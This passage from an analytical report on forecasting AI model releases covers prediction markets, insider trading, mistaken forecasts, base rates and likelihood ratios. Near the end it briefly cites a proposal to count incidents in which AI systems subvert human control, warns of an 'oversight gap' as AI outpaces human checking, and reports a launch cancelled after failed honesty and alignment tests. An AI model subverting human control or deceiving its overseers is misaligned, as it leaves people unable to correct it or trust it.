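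That test is weak evidence about the market's accuracy. The release by 15 September favours the 59 per cent estimate over a 40 per cent one by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Even if the price were always 59 per cent and always matched the true chance, it would take about 480 independent contracts for its average Brier score to beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by two standard errors.

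The crude 64-day rule described earlier came closer to the launch date than either market median. But nobody is known to have used it in advance, and one release is not enough to show which approach is better.

### Whether and when

Fan and colleagues collected all 1.24 billion trades made on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026, across 2.37 million markets. They object to the accuracy figure that Polymarket publishes. In March 2025 the company reported that its prices were 90.4 per cent accurate a month ahead, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 per cent. But 74 per cent of Yes/No contracts settle No, so a forecaster who always answered No would be right about three-quarters of the time and would miss every event.

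Recall is a better measure of warning. It is the share of events that happened for which the price was at least 50 per cent beforehand. The study measured recall for 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, using an AI agent to find the first web report of each. Recall was 43 per cent a week before that report and 56 per cent a day before. For 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, which announce their meeting dates in advance, recall was 98 per cent a week ahead and 100 per cent a day ahead.

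Fan and colleagues then separated the two forecasts that a deadline price combines:

**chance by a given deadline = chance by the last deadline × chance of meeting the given deadline if the event happens by the last one**

A ladder is a set of markets on the same event with different deadlines. On 14 August, Astra's ladder gave an 89 per cent chance of release by the last deadline and, if that happened, a 45 per cent chance of release by 15 September. Multiplied together, these give the 40 per cent price for 15 September. The study split prices in this way for 282 ladders, all on geopolitical conflicts, on each day they had enough trading. It used a logarithmic score because, unlike the Brier score, it splits exactly into a part for whether the event happens and a part for when. The study compared the first part with a forecast based on how often similar events happened, and the second with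 a forecast that spread the same overall chance evenly over the remaining days.

Market prices added 0.25 bits of information a day about whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so only about an eighth of the information concerned timing. The confidence interval for the timing gain includes zero, so prices may have added no information about timing. Nearly all of the measured gain came from days when traders already thought the event was more likely than not.

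The Astra ladder did somewhat better than this average, though this result covers only one ladder on one day. On 14 August traders gave 27 per cent to the period from 1 to 15 September. Spreading the same 89 per cent evenly over the days to 31 October would have given that period 21 per cent.

Another way to get a date from a ladder is to take the first deadline priced at 50 per cent or more. The day before each event in the study, that date was typically 18 days too late, and it was within three days of the event in only 11 of 42 cases. On 14 August, this method would have predicted 30 September for Astra, and a few days later it would have predicted 15 September. Those dates were 26 and 11 days after the public release began.

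Combining the prices of contracts for all the deadlines gives better short-term warnings than using one contract. Fan and colleagues used this method to estimate the chance of an event within seven days. Their estimates had a Brier score of 0.033, against 0.062 for the price of the first contract expiring at least seven days later. Both scores look excellent only because events were rare, occurring within seven days of only 3.9 per cent of the days studied. A constant forecast of 3.9 per cent would have scored 0.038, so the combined estimate was slightly better than the base rate and the single contract was worse. The combined estimate was more useful for identifying days when an event was near. With the warning threshold set to catch half of the events, 26.5 per cent of its warnings were right, nearly seven times the base rate.

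Model releases are probably harder to time than rate decisions but easier than military strikes. A developer chooses the date and prepares customers for it, but seldom announces it far ahead. The study offers some support for this view. One day before the event, the median price was 97 per cent for diplomatic talks, meetings and calls, and 32 per cent for strikes. A release that the developer has already said is coming "soon" should be more like the talks.

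### Accuracy on AI questions

Nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure for forecasts of AI release dates on Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus or Manifold. The closest is *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, an older review of 64 Yes/No questions about AI in general on Metaculus, which combines users' forecasts without trading. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, only modestly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent.

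On Manifold, where people bet mostly play money on many subjects, prices tend to be too high when the outcome is far off. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* puts the average excess at about 8 percentage points early in a market and 1 point near the end. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a similar preference for Yes in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. If release contracts share this bias, a forecaster should reduce early prices a little, although doing so would have made the forecast for Astra worse.

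*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to study calibration, meaning whether events priced at 60 per cent happen about 60 per cent of the time. It found that calibration depends on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading, so a correction to prices taken from one subject may not suit another.

The closest published result is on company earnings. On questions such as whether a company would beat its expected quarterly earnings, prediction market prices were right 78 per cent of the time a day ahead, compared with 62 per cent for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. This suggests that traders can be good at forecasting what companies will report. But the date of an earnings announcement is public, so the result doesn't show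 whether traders could predict a date that a company keeps secret.

### A small group moves most prices

A 2026 study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues attributes accurate prices to a small minority of traders rather than to a large crowd whose errors cancel out. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes that study's data and method in detail. The data cover 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

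The researchers simulated each account's trading 10,000 times, keeping the events, sizes, prices and times of its trades but randomly swapping buying and selling, event by event. They called an account skilled if its real profit was higher than in at least 95 per cent of its simulations. Only 3.14 per cent of accounts qualified, and their trades predicted both the next price changes and the final outcomes.

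The count alone is weak evidence of skill, since up to 5 per cent of accounts could pass such a test by luck. The better evidence is that when the researchers tested skilled accounts on a separate set of events, 44 per cent passed again, far more than luck would produce.

The finding does not show that these traders were insiders. The study pools sports, politics and cryptocurrency markets, and someone who is good at pricing basketball games can pass the test as easily as someone with inside information. The test is also unsuitable for anyone who opens an account, makes one large bet and leaves. A separate screen for that pattern flagged 1,950 accounts, but nobody has reported how many of them had inside information.

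A small contract may not attract any skilled traders. People had traded a total of $161,418 across the five Astra deadlines by 14 August, and an outsider can't tell from the price whether any of that money came from someone well informed.

### Bets on OpenAI's launches

Deadline contracts suit insiders because a person who knows a launch date can buy Yes cheaply while others still doubt that the company will meet the deadline. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 87.5 per cent of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved such contracts. That figure comes from an inventory of only eight publicly documented episodes, covering 32 contracts, and *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes them as suspected cases. One can't tell how strongly insiders prefer deadline contracts without knowing how common these contracts are among similar markets that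 drew no suspicion.

There is one confirmed case of insider trading on prediction markets at an AI developer. In early 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who had used confidential company information on these markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of WIRED's original report. OpenAI has not disclosed the employee's name or trades, so it is unclear whether the trades concerned a model.

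WIRED also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors such as wallet age, trading history and bet size. Some of the bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. That is almost twice the total traded on the Astra ladder by 14 August.

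The cluster is suspicious, but its value as a warning is unknown. The owners could have been employees, friends of employees, business partners or people acting on a rumour, and one person could own all 13 wallets. Unusual Whales described new wallets that had bet correctly. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst would also need to know how often groups of new wallets bet on launches that did not happen.

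In a smaller case in December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a language model by 13 December, and it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Information reported that four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total. They placed the bets over about a week, giving more notice than the browser wallets did, but again nobody has shown that the traders had inside knowledge.

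In the best-known criminal case at a technology company, prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on Google's search rankings between October and December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The case shows how profitable internal data can be, but it is not evidence that anyone at Google bet on a Gemini launch.

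Even a real insider may know only the current plan. Polymarket's market on the next version of Astra, *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), opened on 4 September at 29 per cent for a release by 31 October. An employee who knew that the company was planning an October launch might have thought that was too low. OpenAI cancelled the launch after GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

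### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended informed trading because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes this defence and describes the crackdown that followed. His argument holds for forecasters, because an employee who buys Yes shares moves the price towards the truth, and everyone else can read that price for free.

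However, the information often arrives too late to be much use. In Fan and colleagues' geopolitical events, recall rose from 56 per cent a day ahead to 64 per cent six hours ahead and 78 per cent in the last minute. Some of that rise may reflect early reports that their searches missed. The browser wallets appeared within 40 hours of the launch. By the earlier estimates, safety researchers need one to two weeks' notice of a public release, and cyber defenders one to three months. Two days' notice would mainly help a competitor or rival state that wanted to be ready to study the model.

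Watching wallets may not give any more notice than watching the price. After accounting for current prices, Fan and colleagues found that recent buying by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing did not help predict an event within three days. Their data cover conflicts, and AI launches could be different, but anyone selling alerts about suspicious wallets would need to show that they are.

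Letting insiders trade also has drawbacks. Employees could profit by leaking a date or, if they have enough influence, by delaying a launch. Other traders lose money to them and might leave, which would make prices less reliable in ordinary weeks. Kalshi's data suggest this last problem is limited so far. Bartlett and O'Hara found that informed trades moved prices more in contracts about a single company or person than in broader ones, but the cost of trading was only modestly higher. Traders who bet too readily on Yes in effect covered the losses to insiders.

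Enforcement against insider trading has become stricter. OpenAI and Kalshi both forbid trading on inside information, and in April 2026 American prosecutors brought their first indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, against a soldier accused of using classified plans. If such measures work, prices will depend more on public statements, which supplied most of the useful notice of Astra anyway. Accuracy would suffer most in the last day or two before a launch. Track records from before the crackdown may overstate how accurate the markets are now, because some of that accuracy may have come from people who no longer dare to trade.

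## Why do forecasts of releases fail?

Even people who know a developer's plans can get a release date wrong, because plans change. Outsiders can also attribute a trace to the wrong model, guess the wrong name, or expect a launch that the developer later cancels. The table lists a dated example of each mistake, plus a release that surprised investors even though much of the evidence was public.

| Failure | Case | What people saw | What they inferred | Where the inference failed |
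|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, wrong date | DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Insiders' accounts of the plan | Launch in mid-February, then in early March | The plan slipped or the accounts were wrong |
| Right date, wrong product | OpenAI's Spud, April 2026 | The end of pre-training on a new base | GPT-6 | OpenAI named it GPT-5.5 |
| Right description, wrong developer | Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | A large anonymous model with a long context window | DeepSeek was testing V4 | Xiaomi's model fitted the same description |
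| Real preparations, cancelled model | OpenAI's Arrakis, 2023 | Months of engineering (seen only from inside) | A launch would follow | The model disappointed OpenAI |
| Surprise despite public evidence | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A cheap, capable base model | Very little | Investors did not act on what was public |

### Plans that slipped

On 9 January 2026 The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would launch V4, its next flagship model, in the coming weeks. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the plan. Reuters' *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* relayed the report with a narrower date, mid-February. That timing had a precedent, since DeepSeek had launched its R1 model just before the Lunar New Year holiday in 2025.

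On 27 February, the *Financial Times* reported a second date. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model*, two sources said that DeepSeek was about to release V4. The launch was timed to come before China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on 4 March. *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026) reports that V4 came out on 24 April, and only as a preview. The first date was almost ten weeks too early and the second about seven.

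Some of the preparations were real. The *Financial Times*' sources said that DeepSeek had worked with the chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to make V4 run well on their hardware. That was good evidence that DeepSeek intended to release the model, but not that it would be ready by March. Outsiders can't tell whether the sources described the plan accurately, as Oster did when he warned the Dutch, or were wrong from the start.

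The next two reports were right. On 3 April The Information expected V4 within a few weeks, and a week later CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) correctly put the release in late April. Anyone who had stopped believing the rumours after two false alarms would have ignored both reports.

Developers' public statements can go out of date just as quickly. On 12 February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would release GPT-5 within months and would no longer release o3 as a separate model. On 4 April he said o3 would be released separately after all, explaining that combining everything in one model had been harder than expected. o3 came out twelve days later, and GPT-5 followed in August. A forecaster who relied on the February post would have ruled out o3's release.

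### The right week, the wrong name

In a March 2026 memo, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company had finished pre-training Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong model" internally* relays this from The Information. It adds that OpenAI would shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. Closing a product is expensive, so the planned shutdown was better evidence than Altman's description of the model.

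The memo was right about the timing, since the model came out on 23 April. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) gives the name, which surprised people who had expected GPT-6. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had encouraged that expectation on 2 April by calling Spud "a new pre-train". A company can call its product whatever it likes, so a new base doesn't guarantee a new whole number, though it was reasonable to expect one. A forecast of "GPT-6 by the end of April" would have failed because of the name, even though it had the right model and month.

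Another misidentification involved an anonymous model, Hunter Alpha, which many people thought was V4 when it appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* describes the evidence. The model had about a trillion parameters and could take in a million tokens, which matched what local media expected of V4. Its training data ended in May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. A week after the model appeared, the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that it was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

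V4 did have a context window of about that size, so observers were right about what DeepSeek was building, but they wrongly assumed that only DeepSeek could fit the description. The head of Xiaomi's team had previously worked at DeepSeek, which may explain some of the resemblance. As a result, observers saw signs of a Xiaomi release a week in advance but mistook them for signs of a DeepSeek release.

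### When the developer cancels

In late 2022 OpenAI's engineers began work on a model codenamed Arrakis, which was meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. OpenAI also wanted to finish it to show Microsoft how quickly it could produce new models while the two companies completed a $10 billion deal. The model did not run as efficiently as OpenAI had hoped, and by mid-2023 the company had scrapped the launch, according to *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, 2023).

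An outsider who knew everything about staffing and motives in early 2023, but lacked a test result that didn't exist yet, would probably have forecast a launch. Failed tests also led OpenAI to cancel the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Stanciuc reported. That model was a planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

Forecasters have difficulty judging how much to allow for cancellation. Companies rarely disclose that they have abandoned a model they never announced, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

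### What investors missed before R1

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, on 26 December 2024, almost a month before it released R1 on 20 January 2025, yet people often describe R1 as having come from nowhere. *DeepSeek V4* (2026) puts V3's reported training cost at about $5.5 million, for 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. That figure had been public for a month when technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, as investors asked whether American companies needed to spend so much on computing.

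Grabo notes that most students of intelligence blame warning failures mainly on misperception and faulty analysis, not on a lack of information. People accept evidence that fits what they already believe, and may need a series of shocks before they change their minds about another country. Many investors, for example, believed that frontier models required enormous budgets, and DeepSeek-V3 alone did not change their minds.

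Monitoring data centres would not have helped forecast DeepSeek's V3. Training it over two months needed only about 1,900 chips. With their servers and network, these would draw roughly 3 MW, well below the 10 MW or so at which satellite searches start to work. Reading DeepSeek's publications was cheaper and more informative.

### One report that looks like several

Grabo warns of "false confirmation", which occurs when sources that seem independent repeat information from a single origin. For example, AI Scroll's *DeepSeek V4 Ready for Launch* cited TechNode and PYMNTS as evidence that DeepSeek would release the model within days. Both TechNode (2026) and PYMNTS were relaying the same *Financial Times* report, which was based on a few unnamed people.

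The claim also became stronger as outlets repeated it. TechNode wrote that DeepSeek "plans to release" V4 that week. AI Scroll quoted TechNode as saying "a release this week is certain", but those words do not appear in TechNode's item.

On 12 April, the blog mejba.me (2026) listed Spud's existence and codename as confirmed, citing "independent reporting" by three other sites. One of them, LifeArchitect, mostly collects what companies and news outlets have already published. The blog was right about the codename, but its list of sources gave readers little extra reason to believe it. As with the Jupiter rumour in May, each repetition made the forecast look better supported without adding evidence.

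Tracing every article back to the reporter who spoke to a source removes most, but not all, of the duplication. The Information had two sources for its January forecast of V4, and the *Financial Times* had two for its February forecast. These sources could have been four different people or the same two. Even four people might have learned the date from one internal announcement, in which case a single change of plan would have made all of them wrong.

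### Teasing, secrecy and deception

Developers also cause confusion by promoting models before they are ready. In January 2025, some enthusiasts took teasing posts by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Fortune (2025) reported that the employees had been promoting reasoning models. Altman told people to lower their expectations. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after the article was published.

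Staff posts were a fair sign that something was coming, but they were poor evidence of what it would be. Staff can be just as excited about a small model as about a large one, and they have a commercial reason to sound excited about both. A post that names a model and a week is much more useful to a forecaster than a hint.

Forecasts can also fail because of secrecy, which some developers have strong reasons to maintain. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had forbidden some of its AI researchers and developers to travel abroad. In December the publication reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips. A company using smuggled chips would want to hide its preparations as well as its launch date.

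Besides keeping secrets, developers can deliberately deceive forecasters. Grabo finds that states seldom try to conceal their long-range objectives but often succeed in hiding the time or place of an attack. Simple tricks can work, such as describing troop movements as an exercise. The most successful tricks exploit what the victim already believes, and the victim may never discover them. Similarly, everyone knows that AI developers are working on better models, but a false release date in an internal message could both mislead outsiders and expose a leaker.

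None of the failures above involves a proven lie about a date. Hunter Alpha comes closest to deception, because the chatbot declined to name its developer when Reuters asked. But anonymous trials are a common way to get unbiased feedback, and Xiaomi had not claimed the model was DeepSeek's. Observers largely misled themselves because they were waiting for V4.

A forecast based on an accurate leak can fail because the leak prompts the developer to reschedule the release. Grabo notes that commanders have moved attacks forward or back solely because the enemy might have learned the date. A developer could easily do the same with a launch, since it may have told only a few partners when to expect the model. The forecast would then look wrong to outsiders, even though it was correct when it was made.

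### Do rivals change the date?

In April 2026 three developers released major models within nine days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the 23rd, and DeepSeek released V4 on the 24th. The companies may have been reacting to one another. If so, a forecaster who studied only one company's preparations would miss part of what determined its release date.

The dates weakly support this idea. OpenAI publicly released three flagship models between April and early September, on 23 April, 9 July and 4 September, each within nine days after a new Anthropic model. About 37 per cent of days in that period fell within nine days after an Anthropic release, so three random dates would all do so about one time in twenty.

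However, the nine-day window was chosen to fit the dates, which makes the coincidence look rarer than it was. The later two releases also have other explanations. GPT-5.6 reached the public the day after officials cleared it, and Astra's release had been on hold until its safeguards were ready. Nearly two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out, DeepSeek was reportedly already aiming for a late-April release. A rival's launch may shift a finished model's release by a few days, but this evidence doesn't show that it shifts one by months.

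### North Korea's seventh nuclear test

Analysts of North Korea have mistakenly treated readiness to test as a decision to test for much longer than AI forecasters have made the equivalent mistake about releases. The country has tested six nuclear devices at its Punggye-ri site, the last on 3 September 2017. In 2018 it blew up the entrances to two test tunnels. Reuters' *Construction spotted at N.Korea nuclear test site for first time since 2018* (2022) reported that satellite images from early March 2022 showed the first new construction there since the demolition.

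On 13 June 2022 South Korea's foreign minister said that North Korea's preparations for a nuclear test appeared complete and "now only a political decision remains". CSIS's *New Activity at Punggye-ri Tunnel No. 4* (2022) quotes the remark and reaches the same view from a satellite image taken the next day. Workers had finished restoring Tunnel No. 3 and had planted small trees or bushes outside it, probably for a visit by senior officials.

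In September 2022, South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that North Korea could conduct a nuclear test between 16 October and 7 November if the regime decided to go ahead, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea may conduct 7th nuclear test* (2022). The window fell between a Chinese Communist Party congress and the American midterm elections. No test followed, and the most noticeable change in a satellite photograph of the site from the last day of the window was a new volleyball net.

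Two years later the service said that the North might test after the November 2024 US presidential election, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea may conduct nuclear test after US election* reported. In November 2025 South Korea's military intelligence agency again said that the North could test at short notice. In September 2026 the European Union told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was still concerned about the site's "continued preparedness" (EU, 2026).

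By early December 2026, analysts had been reporting for almost four and a half years that North Korea was ready for a seventh nuclear test, but it had not carried one out. If the chance of a test had been a steady 10 per cent a month, the probability of such a long wait would have been only about 0.4 per cent. Even at 5.5 per cent a month, it would have been about 5 per cent. The tunnel was strong evidence that North Korea could test, but people who expected a test within months had greatly overestimated its value as evidence of intent.

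Deception is possible here too. CSIS's *Punggye-ri Update* (2022) could not determine whether road building near another tunnel was meant to expand the site or mislead foreign observers. The pictures would look the same either way. North Korea may also no longer need the test. 38 North's *Revisiting North Korea’s Nuclear Tests* (2026) suggests that earlier tests may already have given it warheads small enough for many of its missiles.

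Readiness is a better sign of an AI release than of a North Korean nuclear test because a finished model loses value as competitors improve. A restored test tunnel stays useful for years, and North Korea may gain something from the threat alone. But a developer that profits from using a model privately has less reason to hurry, and one that can sell a cheaper model derived from it may never release the original. In either case, the developer, like North Korea, has less to lose by holding back.

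Other events besides the seventh test also mattered. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said in November 2026 that North Korea had been extending its original uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the outside of the extension was complete by late October. An analyst watching only the test tunnels would have seen no test and missed the increase in the country's capacity to make bombs.

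### Correct forecasts that come too late

A release forecast can also miss when a company starts using a model internally. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the first model of its class, 105 days before Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, was publicly released. A forecast that predicted the public release to the day would have been excellent for customers but 15 weeks late for anyone worried about what the company could do with such a model internally.

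The Mythos leak gave 12 days' notice of the restricted release, but internal use had begun 30 days before the leak. Safety researchers and regulators need at least a month's notice of internal deployment, by the earlier estimates. A forecaster would have had to predict Mythos Preview's April announcement by about 25 January to give them that much notice. Outside testing of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was first recorded on 24 January, so the most visible traces at that time probably came from that model. The prediction market Polymarket was also too late with Astra, opening its release contract on 1 August, when OpenAI's staff were already using the model.

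Public releases lagged behind training even in 2022. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when ChatGPT surprised the public late that year. A model that a company never releases is even harder to anticipate, because a forecast of "no release this year" could be accurate without indicating that the model exists.

Internal use matters most if models help to build their successors. Chan and colleagues argue that this could speed up AI progress and widen what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. For example, AI systems might produce experiments and code faster than the remaining human researchers could check them. Public benchmarks mostly measure performance on software tasks, so they don't show how much of its research a company has handed over to AI systems.

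Chan and colleagues propose that companies survey their staff about productivity, record the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and count incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Governments could collect some of these figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. This would address the blind spot around internal use more directly than better release forecasts would. But most of the figures describe work already under way, so officials would usually still learn of a model's internal use after it begins, though sooner than they do now.

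## How can separate signals be combined into one probability?

Several of the failures above came from trusting one trace too much or counting one report several times. A forecaster can guard against both mistakes with the odds formula given earlier, by starting with odds based on how often releases happen anyway and multiplying them by each signal's likelihood ratio. Good estimates of the starting odds and the ratios are hard to find.

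### How often one developer releases a model

Anthropic is a convenient example because it publishes its release dates. The table uses Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the first eleven models and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) for the last. It leaves out Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since previous release | New top public model? |
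|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | Yes |
| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | No |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 | Yes |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | Yes |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | No |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 24 | No |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 | Yes |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | No |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | No |
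| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | No |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 33 | Yes |

That makes twelve releases in a year. Six of them, judging by Anthropic's descriptions, were the most capable Claude model the public could use at the time. If releases come at random around a steady average rate, a standard formula turns the rate into a probability:

**chance of at least one release = 1 − e^(−releases per year × days ÷ 365)**

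At twelve releases a year, the chance of a new Claude model is 37 per cent within 14 days and 63 per cent within 30. For a new top model, at six releases a year, the chances are 21 and 39 per cent. The real dates fit this fairly well. In the 350 days from Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, to Fable 5.2, a new top model was at most two weeks away on 82 days, or 23 per cent of them, compared with the predicted 21 per cent.

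Six releases are not many to base a rate on. A true average of anything from about 2 to 13 a year could plausibly have produced six, so the 21 per cent could be anywhere from 8 to 39. The pace may also be changing, since Anthropic released four of the twelve models between early December 2025 and early June 2026, and eight in the six months after that. This is only weak evidence of acceleration, because a steady rate would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in five, and moving the dividing line to the end of June makes the split six and six.

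The formula also treats every day alike, but developers tend to space out models of the same kind. For example, Anthropic was reported on 25 November to be testing Opus 5.6. It had released five Opus models in a year, so the formula gives a 38 per cent chance of another by 30 December. But 64 days had passed since Opus 5.5. Only two of the previous five gaps between Opus models had lasted that long, and both ended by day 73. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have started above 38 per cent for a new Opus model, then lowered the estimate because Anthropic might not call it 5.6.

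### Why "some release" is the wrong question

For Google, the question "will the company release a model within 30 days?" is of little use because the answer is usually yes. Google (2026) keeps a list of launches for programmers, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) carries its more recent entries. If image, audio, video and robotics models are counted as well as text models, the next launch was at most 30 days away on about 90 per cent of days in the past year. The longest gap since the end of June has been 23 days, so a forecaster who answered yes every day since then would have been right every time.

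Counting only the main text models helps less than one might expect. Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available between 13 October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, the company's fourth model in seven weeks according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, which had become generally available eight days earlier. Neon gained that point only at its highest effort setting, and the two models scored the same when both were set to "high". The bigger change was the cost per task, which fell by about 17 per cent. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, likewise presented the model as frontier-level intelligence at a lower price.

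Neon would matter to a company choosing a supplier but not to a safety researcher waiting for a jump in capability. The researcher could instead ask whether, by the end of January, Google will publicly release a model that scores at least five points higher on the index than its current best model, with each at its highest effort setting. That question has a lower base rate, so evidence can change the probability more. A question about a named model also works if the forecaster allows for a change of name.

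### A worked example with two signals

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that one developer will release a new top model in the next 14 days. The base rate is the 21 per cent calculated above. The likelihood ratios are illustrative.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds for release | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, six releases a year | | 0.26 to 1 | 21% |
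| Testers report a new model | 6 | 1.55 to 1 | 61% |
| A code trace also appears, from an independent source | 4 | 6.2 to 1 | 86% |
| The code trace repeats the testers' leak instead | 1.2 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |

The last two rows are alternatives. They contain the same two pieces of news, yet they differ by 21 percentage points.

Forecasters have to measure the second ratio among cases where the first signal has already appeared. Code traces might turn up before 20 per cent of top releases and in 5 per cent of other fortnights, which gives a ratio of 4. But after a leak from testers, enthusiasts search every app for the new name, and some post doubtful finds. Someone might then report a code trace in 60 per cent of cases when a release is coming and in 50 per cent when it isn't. The ratio drops to 1.2 because the report is nearly as likely without a release as with one.

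Often the forecaster can't tell which situation applies. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the right answer with these numbers is 69 per cent, rather than the midpoint of about 76. Copied reports are much more common than independent ones, so the appearance of a second report makes copying the more likely explanation.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that people monitoring AI progress combine several imperfect signals rather than look for one definitive measure. This is good advice when the signals have different origins. A tester's remark and an entry in a cloud company's catalogue are better evidence than a tester's remark and five articles about it. One way to check for this is to ask whether the second report would exist if the first were false.

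### Estimating a likelihood ratio from a short record

The test proposed earlier for job advertisements works for any signal, provided the record includes fortnights that were not followed by a release as well as those that were. But even a complete record leaves a wide range of plausible likelihood ratios if it is short. In each of the invented records below, the signal appears before 60 per cent of releases and in 10 per cent of other fortnights, so the estimated ratio is 6. The last column shows the probability of a release at each end of the ratio's interval, given the 21 per cent base rate.

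| Releases in the record | Signal before a release | Signal in other fortnights | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio | Chance of release after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 20 | 1.3 to 27 | 26% to 87% |
| 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 2.1 to 17 | 35% to 82% |
| 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 200 | 3.7 to 9.6 | 49% to 71% |

With five releases, the signal could be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive. Ten releases narrow the range, but it still covers most of the scale. A developer that releases six top models a year would need more than eight years to reach fifty, and by then it would surely have changed how it tests and launches them. Pooling releases from several developers reaches fifty sooner, but it assumes that they test and launch models in similar ways.

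A signal that has preceded releases but never given a false alarm has an infinite ratio, so a single sighting would put the probability of a release at 100%. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four counts (signal or no signal, with or without a release). For a signal that appeared before three of five releases and in none of the 20 other fortnights, this gives a ratio of about 24, with an interval from 1.5 to roughly 400.

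In Anthropic's 2026 data, codename sightings were a weaker signal than in the worked example. The 350 days above contain about 25 fortnights, six of which came just before a new top model. Of the year's three codename reports in the earlier table, one fell in those six fortnights and two fell in the other 19. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, with an interval from 0.2 to 15. On that estimate, a sighting raises the chance of a top release within a fortnight from 21 per cent to 29 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the worked example. Three reports are too few to rule out a ratio of 6, but a forecaster without a longer record should use something closer to 1.

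### When an expected signal does not appear

The absence of a signal is also evidence, and its likelihood ratio can be calculated from the same figures. If testers' reports appear before 60 per cent of releases and in 10 per cent of other fortnights, they are missing in 40 per cent and 90 per cent of cases respectively. The likelihood ratio for their absence is 40 ÷ 90, or 0.44, which lowers the estimate from 21 per cent to 10 per cent. The absence of a code trace, which precedes only 20 per cent of releases, has a ratio of 0.84 and lowers the estimate only from 21 per cent to 18 per cent.

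The absence of a signal is most informative when that signal nearly always appears before a release, but it counts as evidence only if someone has looked for it. If nobody searched the cloud catalogues this week, the lack of a report about them should not change the forecast. Even a thorough search may not distinguish a developer that has learned to hide its test names from one with nothing to test.

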